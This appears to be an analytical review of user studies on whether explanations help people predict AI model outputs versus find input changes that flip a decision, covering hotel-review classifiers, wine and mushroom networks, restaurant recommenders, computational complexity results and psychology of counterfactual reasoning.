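In all three groups, people were least accurate and slowest when looking for a change that would flip the decision. Averaged over the groups, they scored 23 points lower on this task than on forward prediction.

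Error detection had only two possible answers, so a guesser would get half of those questions right. The other two tasks offered at least four options. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share who know it is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c is the chance level. With exactly four options, this gives 68% for forward prediction, 37% for change finding and 71% for error detection. By this estimate, error detection was barely easier than forward prediction, and most of its lead in raw score came from lucky guesses. The gap between forward prediction and change finding grows to 31 points, or to between 23 and 31 if both tasks had more than four options.

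Waterschoot and colleagues planned to compare the explanations and to check whether their effect depended on the strategy. They added comparisons between strategies and between tasks afterwards, and for the tasks they reported averages without a significance test. Given the spread of the scores, the 23-point gap is nearly seven standard errors wide, so it would almost certainly appear again with new participants. It might not appear with new questions, because each participant answered only two of each kind, and the difficulty of a change-finding question depends on the options it offers. In the example above, a change that raised B's total by six points would be easier to spot than one that raised it by two.

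The extra time fits Waterschoot and colleagues' suggestion that people answered a change-finding question by making several forward predictions in a row. One attention check on the same page as the first change-finding question may have added a few seconds to the average, but it can't explain a whole minute. Slack and colleagues found the reverse for what-if prediction, but their participants could still see a finished calculation, whereas these participants had to start again with a new table of ratings.

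The questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* also uses multiple choice for change finding, but its forward-prediction questions require more than choosing a label. Participants who think the network would give a sequence of student actions the label in question must also name the numbered pattern that the sequence matches. This makes it harder to score by guessing, which removes one advantage that forward prediction has over change finding in other studies.

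### When people can test their changes

Someone who wants a different answer from a real system can often try again and see what happens. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants do this with two classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are bad at telling these apart, with about 60% accuracy, while the classifiers reached 88% and 90%. Arora and colleagues chose this task because a classifier that does so much better than people must rely on patterns they don't notice, and because people with few firm ideas about fake reviews are less likely to confuse their own opinion with the classifier's.

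One classifier was a logistic regression that gave every word a weight. The other was BERT, a large neural network already trained on a great deal of text, which Arora and colleagues adapted to label reviews. For each review, the participant first guessed the classifier's label, then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's *confidence*, the probability it assigned to the label it had chosen. A few seconds after each edit, the screen showed the new confidence and label. The task ended if the label flipped.

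The edits had to leave the guest's account of the stay intact. Participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but they could not add that the staff had been unfriendly. Arora and colleagues rejected submissions that deleted half the original words or changed most of the text, and read the rest to check that they followed the rules.

In one review from the study, a guest warns readers to stay away from a hotel with rude staff and dusty rooms. The classifier labels the review as fake, and highlights show that the words "My" and "family" contribute to this label. Changing "looked nice" to "were nice" lowers the classifier's confidence by 1.3 points, to 96.8%. To flip the label, the participant would have to lower the confidence below 50% without changing what the guest says about the hotel.

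The study had 173 participants from Mechanical Turk, about 25 in each of seven groups. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews, with highlights if their group had an explanation, and 10 test reviews without highlights. A test review followed every two training reviews, to avoid the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's participants had complained about. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip.

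Without explanations, participants guessed the label correctly 53% of the time for the logistic regression and 57% for BERT. In the test, they flipped 15% of the logistic regression's labels and 12% of BERT's. These figures don't measure a gap between the tasks, because random guessing gets half the labels right, while random word swaps hardly ever flip a label when the classifier is very confident. The low flip rates do suggest that finding a change can still be difficult when people can try one idea after another, although limits on what they could edit caused part of the difficulty here.

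### Explanations that help with one task and not the other

Arora and colleagues tested several explanations, all of which highlighted words by how strongly they pushed the classifier towards a label. For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own weights. BERT has no such weights, so one group saw highlights from LIME and another from *integrated gradients*, both local methods. Integrated gradients moves from a neutral starting point to the actual review in small steps and adds up each word's influence on the output along the way.

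Two other groups saw highlights from a surrogate for BERT, a linear model trained to reproduce BERT's labels. To train it, Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 extra hotel reviews and labeled them with BERT. The surrogate agreed with BERT on 88% of the reviews. It is a global explanation because it gives each word the same weight in every review. One of these groups also saw what Arora and colleagues call global cues, a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label.

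| Classifier and explanation | Labels guessed correctly | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped in test | Average fall in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
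| BERT, surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, surrogate's weights and cues | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

The training and test reviews differed, so the figures are best compared within a column. No explanation reliably improved people's guesses. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because participants could experiment with the classifier and because even the weights of a linear model, which researchers usually regard as easy to interpret, made no difference. Participants always guessed before the highlights appeared, so their guesses reflect what they had learned from earlier reviews.

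In the editing task, the surrogate's weights and cues together raised the share of flipped labels in the test by 18.7 points (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6), more than doubling it, although neither the highlights nor the list was on the screen at the time. The effect of the same explanation on guessing was −1.7 points (−6.9 to 3.6), so any improvement in people's predictions was four points at most.

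The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. In the test, the surrogate's weights without the list raised the flip rate by about seven points, but the interval includes zero. Integrated gradients helped only while people could see the highlights, and LIME did not help even then. Arora and colleagues write that seeing the logistic regression's weights during training led to a significantly larger fall in confidence in the test, at the 5% level. In their table of effects, the same result is significant only at the 10% level, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points. The weights raised the flip rate by 29 points during training, but it is doubtful how much of that benefit lasted.

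LIME failed because its highlights were a poor guide to which words to edit, not because participants ignored them. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected by chance. This was a higher share than with any other method. But editing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the surrogate.

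Arora and colleagues had expected that asking people to edit reviews might reveal knowledge that asking them to predict labels would not. Predicting a label requires judging how all the words in a review combine, but a person can lower the classifier's confidence by knowing just a few words that push it one way or the other. A participant who has learned that "my" and "family" count towards "fake" can lower the confidence by deleting them, without knowing whether the other hundred words will outweigh them.

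The live display told participants when they had changed the input enough to flip the decision, whereas Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants had to judge the distance to the decision boundary themselves. Finding a change with feedback may therefore test whether people know which way to change the input, while finding one without feedback also tests whether they know how far.

Some of the improvement may also have come from memorising the list of cues, with little understanding of the classifier. About a fifth of the words that participants added or deleted in the test were on the list. But they could have used the same list for prediction, by counting how many words of each kind a review contained, and there is no sign in the scores that this helped.

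An explanation's benefits in forward prediction also don't always carry over to change finding. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, seeing the rules raised forward accuracy by 11 points for the wines and 15 for the mushrooms, while seeing the weights or the hybrid had no significant effect. When the mushrooms were shown beside an explanation, people with rules scored 13 points higher in forward prediction than people with weights. In change finding, however, rules had no significant advantage for the mushrooms, and for the wines, people with rules scored 17 points lower than people with weights.

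On the wines, people who had weights did better than people who had rules at finding changes, as they had in forward prediction from memory, where they led by eight points. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that limits on memory did not affect change finding in their study, so the difficulty of remembering rules may not explain the difference. They also noticed that people who had rules moved the sliders less far. A tree gives exact thresholds, such as an alcohol content of 11%, and they think that participants probably moved the attribute just past the threshold. This follows the instruction to make the smallest change that works, but it succeeds only if the network's decision changes at about the same point as the tree's.

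Waterschoot and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on the six questions taken together (p = 0.23), whichever strategy the system used. They did not test each task separately. With the sentence, average scores were eight points higher for forward prediction, nine for error detection and two for change finding. Based on the spread of the scores, the margin of error for change finding is about 13 points either way, so a moderate benefit is possible. The bar chart, which marked the ratings that had decided the recommendation, did no better than the sentence alone.

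Waterschoot and colleagues suspect that people stop looking for information once they feel they understand well enough, and that the ratings and past recommendations alone gave them that feeling. This is plausible for forward prediction, where people without explanations scored 73%, but less convincing for change finding, where they got nearly half the questions wrong. The explanations may instead have lacked the information people needed for that task. People who read that a restaurant has the highest total learn how the system chose it, but they still have to calculate how much it won by and which changes would overturn the result.

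### Self-rated understanding after the test

Participants in the restaurant study rated their own understanding after the training and again after the six test questions. Each time, they rated how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they could predict how it would behave. The average rating was lower after the test. Waterschoot and colleagues cite this as a sign that the scenarios were not too easy, but they did not test whether the drop was significant, and they used only the later rating in their main analysis.

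The fall in ratings suggests that some participants overestimated their understanding after studying examples, and that trying to use what they had learned lowered their opinion of it. The fall cannot be attributed to finding changes in particular, because participants answered all three kinds of question between the two ratings.

Even after the fall, people rated their understanding at 5.5 on average, on a scale that went up to 7, although they had got 47% of the change-finding questions wrong. The differences in ratings between strategies also didn't match the differences in scores. People who had seen the additive strategy rated their understanding higher than people who had seen approval voting (p = 0.001), but the only reliable difference on the test questions was that the least-misery group did better than the approval-voting group (p = 0.024).

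## Why is working backwards from a decision harder?

The best-supported explanation is that counterfactual reasoning takes more steps than predicting a model's output. Answering a what-if question can require two predictions, and finding a change that would alter the decision also requires a search. People also seem to save effort by using shortcuts that often fail, although much of the evidence for this comes from a computer simulation. There is less reason to think that people are bad at counterfactual thinking in general, because it makes reasoning easier in some psychological experiments.

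### Two predictions and a comparison

Suppose someone has to say whether a change will alter a model's output, and doesn't know what the output was to begin with. One method is to predict the output before the change, predict it again afterwards, and compare the two. If the model has two outputs, and the person predicts each one correctly with probability p, the comparison can come out right in two ways. Both predictions may be right, which has probability p² if the errors are independent. Or both may be wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². In that case the errors cancel, because the person has mistaken each output for the other but is still right about whether they differ. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

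p² + (1 − p)².

For someone who gets 90% of forward predictions right, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The loss in accuracy is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.75 and accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. The loss is zero for someone who is always right or is guessing. A study whose participants find forward prediction very easy or almost impossible will therefore show little gap, even if they all answer what-if questions by this method.

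The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person who misunderstands a rule may misapply it both times, and such mistakes tend to cancel. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the probability of making exactly one error is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If p is 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the person would answer 91% of the what-if questions correctly, compared with 90% of the forward ones.

In the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, people could have answered what-if questions by predicting the output before and after the change. But accuracy on these questions fell further than two independent predictions would explain, and a positive correlation between errors would have made the fall smaller. Either the second prediction was harder than the first, or people were using a different method. Perhaps some of them found it hard to go back to the rules and look for a different line when they had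 just settled on one.

In the studies by Slack and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal, people could answer a counterfactual question by making one new prediction. This is consistent with the small or uncertain gaps those studies found between prediction and counterfactual reasoning. The drop in performance on Slack and colleagues' neural network needs another explanation, such as the number of subtotals people had to update.

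When people choose from a list of changes, they have to make even more predictions. Waterschoot and colleagues suggested that this was why their participants took so long over the restaurant recommendations, and a rough calculation supports them. It assumes that a person checks four possible changes in random order, judges each one correctly 76% of the time (the study's average score for forward prediction), stops at the first that seems to work, and guesses if none does. This person would choose the right change 55% of the time, after checking 2.2 changes on average. The participants scored 53% and took 2.1 times as long as they did over a forward prediction. The close agreement is partly luck, since some questions may have had more than four options and checking an altered table may be quicker than reading a new one. Still, repeated forward prediction is enough to produce a gap of that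 size, even if thinking backwards is not especially difficult in itself.

### Searching for a change

Without a list, people have to come up with the change themselves. Take a linear explanation with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a case with values of 1, 4 and 2. The total is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1. If the model answers "yes" when the total is zero or more, its answer here is "no", and forward prediction requires only the sign. Flipping the answer takes several more steps:

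1. Find the distance to the decision boundary. The total has to rise by 1.
2. Choose an attribute to change.
3. Divide the required rise by that attribute's weight. For the first attribute this gives 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, so its value must go from 1 to 1.5. The second would have to fall from 4 to 3, and the third would have to rise from 2 to 4.
4. Check that the new value is allowed. If the first attribute is a number of children, 1.5 is impossible. If the third attribute cannot go above 3, raising it to its limit leaves the total at −0.5, and the answer is still "no".

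When a change fails the last check, the person has to go back and choose another attribute or a larger change.

Rough arithmetic is also riskier here than in forward prediction. A person who ignores the third attribute because its weight is small gets a total of 2 − 4 = −2, which has the right sign. If the third value were −2 instead of 2, the true total would be −3, and the shortcut would still give the right prediction. But someone who used it to find a change would raise the first value by 1, which would bring the true total only to −1 and leave the decision unchanged. An error in the total affects a forward prediction only if it changes the sign, whereas any underestimate of the distance to zero makes the proposed change too small, unless the person adds a safety margin.

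A decision tree needs no division, but it can mislead people in another way. Suppose a bank's tree first asks about income and then about debt:

- If income is below £40,000, approve when debt is below £5,000 and otherwise refuse.
- If income is £40,000 or more, approve when debt is below £20,000 and otherwise refuse.

An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £25,000. A person can predict the refusal with two comparisons. The most obvious change, raising the income to the £40,000 threshold at the top of the tree (the root), still leads to a refusal because the debt is too high for the other branch as well. To find this out, a person has to make another forward prediction by following the altered case down the tree. The only single change that works is to cut the debt below £5,000.

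For a second applicant, who also earns £30,000 but owes £10,000, raising the income to £40,000 does change the decision. The same change can therefore work for one applicant and fail for another, even though both started on the same path and received the same answer. Crossing the last threshold on the path is more likely to work, because it usually leads straight to a neighbouring outcome with the opposite label.

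### How hard is the search for a computer?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied whether finding a change is harder for some kinds of model than for others. They considered models whose attributes and outputs are all yes-or-no, and asked whether changing at most k attributes of a given input can change the output. They compared the kinds of model by how quickly the time needed to answer this question grows with the size of the model, and did the same for two other questions about explanations. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

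| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k attributes flip the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are some k of the input's values enough to guarantee its output, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| With some values fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

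For a weighted sum, the computer ranks the attributes by how far switching each one would move the total towards the boundary. It then switches the top k, skipping any that would move the total away from the boundary, and checks whether the output has changed.

For a tree, the computer works upwards from the outcomes. An outcome with the desired label needs no changes, and one with the wrong label is ruled out. At each question, the computer compares the number of changes needed on the input's own branch with the number needed on the other branch, which includes one extra change for switching, and keeps the smaller number. In the bank's tree, if each question counts as a separate yes-or-no attribute, the first applicant can reach "approve" with one change by staying on the low-income branch, but needs two if they cross to the other branch.

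For a neural network, checking a proposed change takes one run of the model, but finding one can be much harder. Barceló and colleagues showed that a fast way to find the smallest change to a network would also solve an NP-complete problem, which asks whether k points in a diagram are enough to touch every line. Proposed answers to NP-complete problems are quick to check. A fast method for solving one of these problems would solve them all, but nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With 100 attributes, there are about 75 million ways to change exactly five, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical.

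The mathematical distinction between checking a change and finding one resembles the distinction between what-if prediction and change finding. But the mathematics concerns the worst cases as models grow, and the models in user studies are tiny. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used six attributes and let participants change only one. If all six had been yes-or-no attributes, participants free to change any number of them would have had only 63 altered inputs to try.

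People's results also don't follow the table closely. Participants did badly at change finding even with trees and weights, for which the search is fast. They also did worse with trees than with weights on the wines, which the first row gives no reason to expect.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case, and they don't claim it is the right measure of how well people understand a model. They tested whether common beliefs about interpretable models have a mathematical counterpart. Under standard assumptions, they found a counterpart to the belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They also found support for the belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. For a restricted class of networks, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. But they couldn't rank trees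 and linear models overall, because the order depends on the question.

*Hard to Explain* (2024) later added a version of the check that a new value is allowed. It restates the smallest-change problem with a second function that indicates whether an altered input is a case the model is meant to handle. A change that flips the output but produces an impossible applicant would not count.

### Memory and shortcuts

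To learn how people approach these tasks, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working on the wines or the mushrooms. Each student did ten trials of forward prediction and ten of change finding with weights, and the same number of each with rules. The experimenters gave some guidance during the trials, so they did not report scores. They identified seven strategies from the recordings.

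| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplies the most important values by their weights and adds the results roughly |
| Forward prediction | Weights | Feature attribution | Skips the arithmetic and judges by which values look high and which way each attribute pushes |
| Forward prediction | Rules | Traversal | Follows the tree from the top, comparing one value at a time with a threshold |
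| Change finding | Weights | Inverse calculation | Divides the required change in the total by one attribute's weight |
| Change finding | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Picks an attribute that seems influential and moves it until the output feels likely to flip |
| Change finding | Rules | Threshold crossing | Moves a value past a threshold on the path, usually the first or the last |
| Change finding | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeats a change from an earlier trial |

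Some students had the same difficulties as in the linear example above. One divided 290 by a weight of 90 and got "3 point something". Another set a wine's alcohol content to its minimum and realised that this wasn't enough because the weight was too small. When using rules, one student liked crossing the root threshold because he could change the same attribute every time without following the branches. This strategy fails for the bank's first applicant.

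When the weights were hidden, some students remembered them well enough to keep making rough forward calculations, but nobody managed an inverse calculation from memory, which requires the total as well as a weight. One student said, "I will probably not calculate everything". Instead, people relied on a general sense of which attributes mattered or on what they had done before.

These strategies form part of CoXAM, the simulation that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to the 340 participants in their main study. It has a memory in which facts fade with time and become easier to recall with use. The strength of a remembered fact is

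ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) − m + noise,

where each t is the time since the person used the fact and m counts the mismatches between the fact and what the person is trying to recall. Recall fails if the strength is below a threshold. Ignoring noise and mismatches, and measuring time in seconds, a fact that someone used 4 and 16 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.3. One minute later, this has dropped to −1.4.

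People can recall a weight as a single fact, prompted by the attribute's name. To follow a tree from memory, they must recall the attribute at each question, its threshold, and where each branch leads. If they forget one of these, they can't follow the rest of the tree, which may be why seeing the tree improved people's predictions and seeing the weights did not.

Memory matters less in change finding. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues made recall harder in the simulation, the simulation's success at change finding fell only modestly. They think people had already absorbed the explanations during forward prediction, so memory could matter more for people with less practice.

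In CoXAM, a strategy's value also depends on effort. It is the probability of success minus a penalty for the time the strategy takes, counting about one second for each number a person reads and two for each mental calculation. For the mushrooms, with the explanation on the screen, inverse calculation succeeded on 49% of simulated trials and repeating an earlier change on 33%. If each second carried a penalty of two percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration, repeating would be the better choice when it saved more than about eight seconds. The simulation learns by trial and error which strategies are worth the time, first on four other datasets.

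For forward prediction, the simulation matched human accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical difference of 1.8 percentage points across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and whether the explanation was visible. For change finding, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical difference was about three times as large. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had tuned the simulation to the same people's responses, so these figures don't measure how well it would predict the behaviour of new participants.

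According to CoXAM, people with rules repeated an earlier change on about 43% of change-finding trials, a figure inferred from the simulation. The students who thought aloud did describe repeating themselves, but nobody recorded what the 340 participants were thinking. A person who moves the alcohol content past 11% on trial after trial may be copying an earlier change or deliberately crossing the root threshold each time, and the two can look much the same. The simulation also learns from whether its changes flip the network's output, whereas participants never found out during this task whether theirs did.

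A much simpler account does almost as well as CoXAM at predicting which attribute people chose to change. It includes no memory or strategies, and assumes only that people pick attributes in proportion to their average influence on the network. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, on which lower scores are better. The criterion normally adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, about 3.7 points for 40 trials. The scores for forward prediction include this penalty, but CoXAM's scores for change finding do not, even though the researchers tuned three parameters for each participant. With all three penalties added, the simpler account would score better in four of the six groups. One of the parameters mainly affects how far people move the slider, and without its penalty CoXAM would lead in those four groups by less than two points.

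Even if the 43% is right, repeating earlier changes accounts for only a small part of the gap. In the simulation, crossing a threshold worked on about 31% of wine trials and 47% of mushroom trials, compared with 23% and 32% for repeating an earlier change. If people with rules had always crossed a threshold instead of repeating changes, their success would have risen by roughly four points on the wines and seven on the mushrooms. On the wines, they were at least 37 points worse at change finding than at forward prediction, so most of their failures must have another cause. By these figures, more than half of the failures happened when the simulated person was using the tree and not just repeating a change.

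### Thinking about what did not happen

The difficulties described so far could arise with any calculation that someone has to repeat or run in reverse, but some psychologists hold that counterfactual thought adds difficulties of its own. Byrne (2026) proposes in *Imaginative Thought* that people who hear "if there had been roses in the shop then there would have been lilies" think of two possibilities from the start. One is the conjecture, in which the shop had both flowers, and the other is the presumed reality, in which it had neither. When people hear a factual sentence such as "if there are roses then there are lilies", they initially think only of the first possibility.

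According to Byrne, comparing reality with an alternative requires enough working memory to hold both, the ability to set reality aside while thinking about the alternative, and the ability to switch attention between them. She bases this list on studies of children, whose skill at such comparisons keeps developing throughout middle childhood. The same demands could arise in change finding. A person has to remember which values belong to the refused applicant and which to the altered one, and ignore the word "refuse" on the screen while working out what the model would do with the altered case.

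Eye movements provide some evidence that people do think of both possibilities. *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments that tracked where Spanish students looked while they listened to short stories. In the first experiment, the screen showed a picture of oranges and pears, the same picture crossed out, and two similar pictures of other fruit. When students heard "if there had been oranges, then there would have been pears", they looked more at the uncrossed picture within 0.3 seconds of the word "oranges", and more at the crossed-out one within 0.65 seconds. When they heard the factual version, they looked more at the uncrossed picture only.

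These averages hide large differences between people. Of the 23 students in the first experiment, 11 looked only at the uncrossed picture, 7 only at the crossed-out one, and 5 at both. In the second experiment, the numbers were 10, 4 and 4. In total, only 9 of 41 people looked at both pictures. The other 32 may still have had both possibilities in mind, since people can think about something without looking at a picture of it, but the experiments don't show that they did.

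Researchers also disagree about the theory. Kulakova and Nieuwland (2016), in *Understanding Counterfactuality*, describe the suppositional theory as the theory's main rival, and Orenes and colleagues cite theorists who believe that people simulate only the imagined alternative. In support of the theory, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, cite brain-imaging research in which counterfactual thinking drew on more processes than other hypothetical thinking did.

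Even if people do represent two possibilities, this can help them reason backwards. For example, someone who reads "If Abi had pressed the button the machine would have stopped" and then learns that the machine did not stop can infer that Abi did not press the button. Byrne reports that people make this inference, from a result to what came before it, far more often from the counterfactual sentence than from "If Abi pressed the button the machine stopped". Her explanation is that the counterfactual wording has already made them think of the case in which nobody pressed the button and the machine kept going.

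People can also think of alternatives quickly when many would work. In experiments that Byrne describes, participants read about immoral acts, such as an airline passenger demanding that a Muslim passenger be moved to another seat, and imagined circumstances in which the acts would be acceptable. Their acceptability ratings rose from around 5 or 10 out of 100 to around 45 or 50, even when they had only 20 seconds to read about an act and jot down a thought. But they could choose any circumstances that seemed reasonable to them. In change finding, the alternative has to satisfy a particular formula, and a change that sounds reasonable may not produce the required decision.

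The alternatives that come to mind most easily may also be the wrong ones for a given model. Byrne describes a story in which a woman can win chocolates by doing a sum in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard sum inside, and fails. When people were asked how things could have turned out differently, they tended to say she could have chosen the other envelope. They were less likely to mention more time or a pen and paper, which were outside her control. Someone looking for a way to reverse a loan refusal might also think first of things an applicant can control, such as debt, even if the model gives them little weight. This is less likely to explain the wine results, since few people have strong feelings about whether a wine's acidity or sulphates would be easier to change.

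Research on cause and effect gives another reason to doubt that reasoning backwards is always harder. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) compared people's judgements of how likely an effect is given a cause with their judgements of how likely a cause is given an effect. People tended to neglect alternative causes when reasoning forwards, but not backwards. For example, someone estimating how likely a lawn is to be wet if the sprinkler has been on should also allow for rain. The researchers found this pattern of neglect in one study of medical professionals thinking about mental illness and two of undergraduates thinking about other subjects.

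Finding a change that would reverse a model's output resembles diagnosis only in that both work backwards from a result. A doctor who reasons from a symptom to a disease has to weigh possible causes against each other to estimate what probably happened. A person trying to reverse a model's output can already see every attribute and needs only one change that works, so overlooking a second one does no harm.

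The forward error may be more relevant. A person who raises the first applicant's income to £40,000 and expects an approval has considered income but neglected the debt that still leads to a refusal. This is only an analogy, because people in the causal studies overlooked a possible cause of the effect, whereas this person overlooks something that prevents it.

A related 2012 study by Bes, Sloman and colleagues is even harder to apply. It found that people judged an event more probable when the evidence was one of its causes than when it was one of its effects, even though the statistics were the same. The result is about how probable people think an event is, so it could help explain why a forward prediction feels more certain than a backward one, but not why people get fewer answers right when working backwards.

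## How much of the gap comes from the test or the explanation?

The test and the explanation may account for most of the gap in the wine study, where the gap is widest. The study's two tasks differed in more than the reasoning they required, although Bin Rawshan and colleagues call counterfactual tasks "inherently harder" than forward prediction. When participants had to change the network's output, guessing was less likely to succeed, nobody told them whether they were right, and they could move only one slider. They also had to work near the decision boundary, where the explanations were least accurate. The other studies had fewer of these problems, so their gaps are harder to attribute to the test or the explanation.

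### Correcting for lucky guesses

The wine scores need the same correction for guessing as the restaurant scores, (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c is the chance level. People with rules got 63.9% of forward predictions right from memory, against a chance level of 50%, which corrects to (0.639 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 27.8%. The same people changed the output on 26.8% of trials. If random edits never changed the output, the 37-point gap would shrink to one point. The gap for weights would also shrink to one point, because a forward score of 72.3% corrects to 44.6%, and people with weights changed the output on 43.6% of trials.

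Random edits must sometimes work, and the corrected gap grows with their success rate:

| Assumed success rate of random edits | Rules: corrected change finding | Rules: gap (points) | Weights: corrected change finding | Weights: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 1.0 | 43.6% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.7% | 9.1 | 37.3% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 8.5% | 19.3 | 29.5% | 15.1 |

However, guessing can't explain the whole gap. When people could see the tree, their forward score was 74.8%, or 49.6% after correcting for guessing. The corrected score is still at least 23 points above their change-finding score, whatever the success rate of random edits.

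Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not report how often a random edit would work. Their "Random" model only predicts which attribute people will choose, giving each of the six an equal chance. The nearest substitute is the simulated strategy of repeating an earlier change, which worked on 21% to 25% of wine trials. It is a poor substitute, because the earlier change may have been sensible. A random edit might also work more often, since it can move a slider a long way and participants were told not to.

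The missing chance level for change finding would be easy to measure. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) define the responsiveness of an attribute as the proportion of possible changes to it that produce the desired output. For the toy bank's original applicant, 58% of the positions on the income slider lead to approval, compared with 4% for debt and 80% for years in the job. The average of the three is the random guesser's 47%. For attributes that vary continuously, Cheon and colleagues estimate the proportion by running the model on 500 sampled values. Doing the same for each wine and averaging the results would give the chance level.

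In the other studies, correcting for chance makes the gap larger. Guessing would score 50% on both of Slack and colleagues' tasks, so the correction doubles the six-point gap on the neural network to 12 points. In the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues, the what-if question was easier to guess because it had a yes-or-no answer, while forward prediction used tick-boxes, but people still did worse on the what-if question.

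Someone who would get 90% of the forward predictions right would get between 62% and 86% of the what-if questions right, depending on the experiment. If ticking boxes at random hardly ever produced a correct forward answer, then after correcting for guessing, this person knew about 90% of the forward answers but only 24% to 72% of the what-if answers. Random ticking must have worked occasionally, because Lage and colleagues accepted any combination of correct categories. For example, where a rule allowed dairy or vegetables, ticking either one was enough. But even a 20% chance of success would lower the forward figure only from 90% to 87.5%.

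### Order, feedback and timing

In each round, Lage and colleagues asked a verification question, then a forward prediction question, then a what-if question. Each person went through four or six rounds. Tiredness can't have had much effect, because the what-if question came right after forward prediction and a new round began straight afterwards. The questions in a round also had the same logical structure, so any practice effect should have made the what-if question easier.

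A more serious possibility is that people misread the what-if questions, though probably not often enough to explain the whole gap. Lage and colleagues had heard informally that the verification and what-if questions were hard to tell apart, so they highlighted each question type in a different colour. Someone who confused the two would have judged whether the meal suited the alien instead of whether the change made a difference, and would have been right half the time. In the experiment with the smallest difference between the two question types, a person who got 90% of verification questions right would have got 79% of what-if questions right. Misreading could produce that drop only if it affected more than a quarter of the what-if questions. That seems unlikely, since everyone had passed a practice round with all three types and found out after every answer whether it was correct.

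The order matters more in the wine and mushroom study, where change finding always came after forward prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced order effects. Their regressions include the trial number, but that can't separate the difficulty of change finding from the effect of always doing it second. The only way to separate them is to have some people start with change finding, which means testing those people before they know the model.

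Feedback is a bigger concern than tiredness. People got 40 rounds of feedback on forward prediction and none on change finding, so the study in effect compares a task they had trained for with one they hadn't. Feedback on change finding could also have taught them that an edit just past the explanation's threshold often failed and that they should move the slider further.

Timing is a minor issue that affects only the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues. Their attention check came with just one of the two change-finding questions, so it would have had to take two minutes to account for the extra minute per question. Tiredness is also a poor explanation, because people did best on error detection, which the study seems to have presented last.

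### Right about the cases, wrong about the boundary

The 90% agreement between each explanation and the network sounds accurate enough, but the figure describes the test cases before anyone edits them. Suppose the network labels a wine Type 2 if its alcohol content is at least 11.5%, and the tree places the threshold at 11%. Ten wines might then look like this:

| Alcohol content of the wines | Network | Tree | Smallest edit across the tree's threshold | Network after the edit |
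|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5%, 9.8%, 10.2%, 10.6% | Type 1 | Type 1 | Raise to 11.1% | Type 1, no change |
| 11.3% | Type 1 | Type 2 | Lower to 10.9% | Type 1, no change |
| 11.6%, 11.7%, 11.8%, 11.9%, 12% | Type 2 | Type 2 | Lower to 10.9% | Type 1, changed |

The tree agrees with the network on nine out of ten wines, but a participant who follows it perfectly changes the network's output for only five. The two models disagree only when alcohol is between 11% and 11.5%. One wine starts in that range, and the edits move the four weakest wines into it. Raising those four to 11.6% would have worked. The participant's mistake, if it is one, was to trust the tree and follow the instruction to change the attribute "just enough".

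This appears to have happened in the study. Bin Rawshan and colleagues scored their simulated participants' edits twice, once by whether the edit changed the network's output and once by whether it changed the explanation's output. The figures below are for trials with the explanation on the screen.

| Dataset and strategy | Changed the explanation's output | Changed the network's output |
|---|---|---|
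| Wine, threshold crossing (rules) | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Wine, inverse calculation (weights) | 57.0% | 47.3% |
| Wine, inverse feature attribution (weights) | 55.8% | 50.3% |
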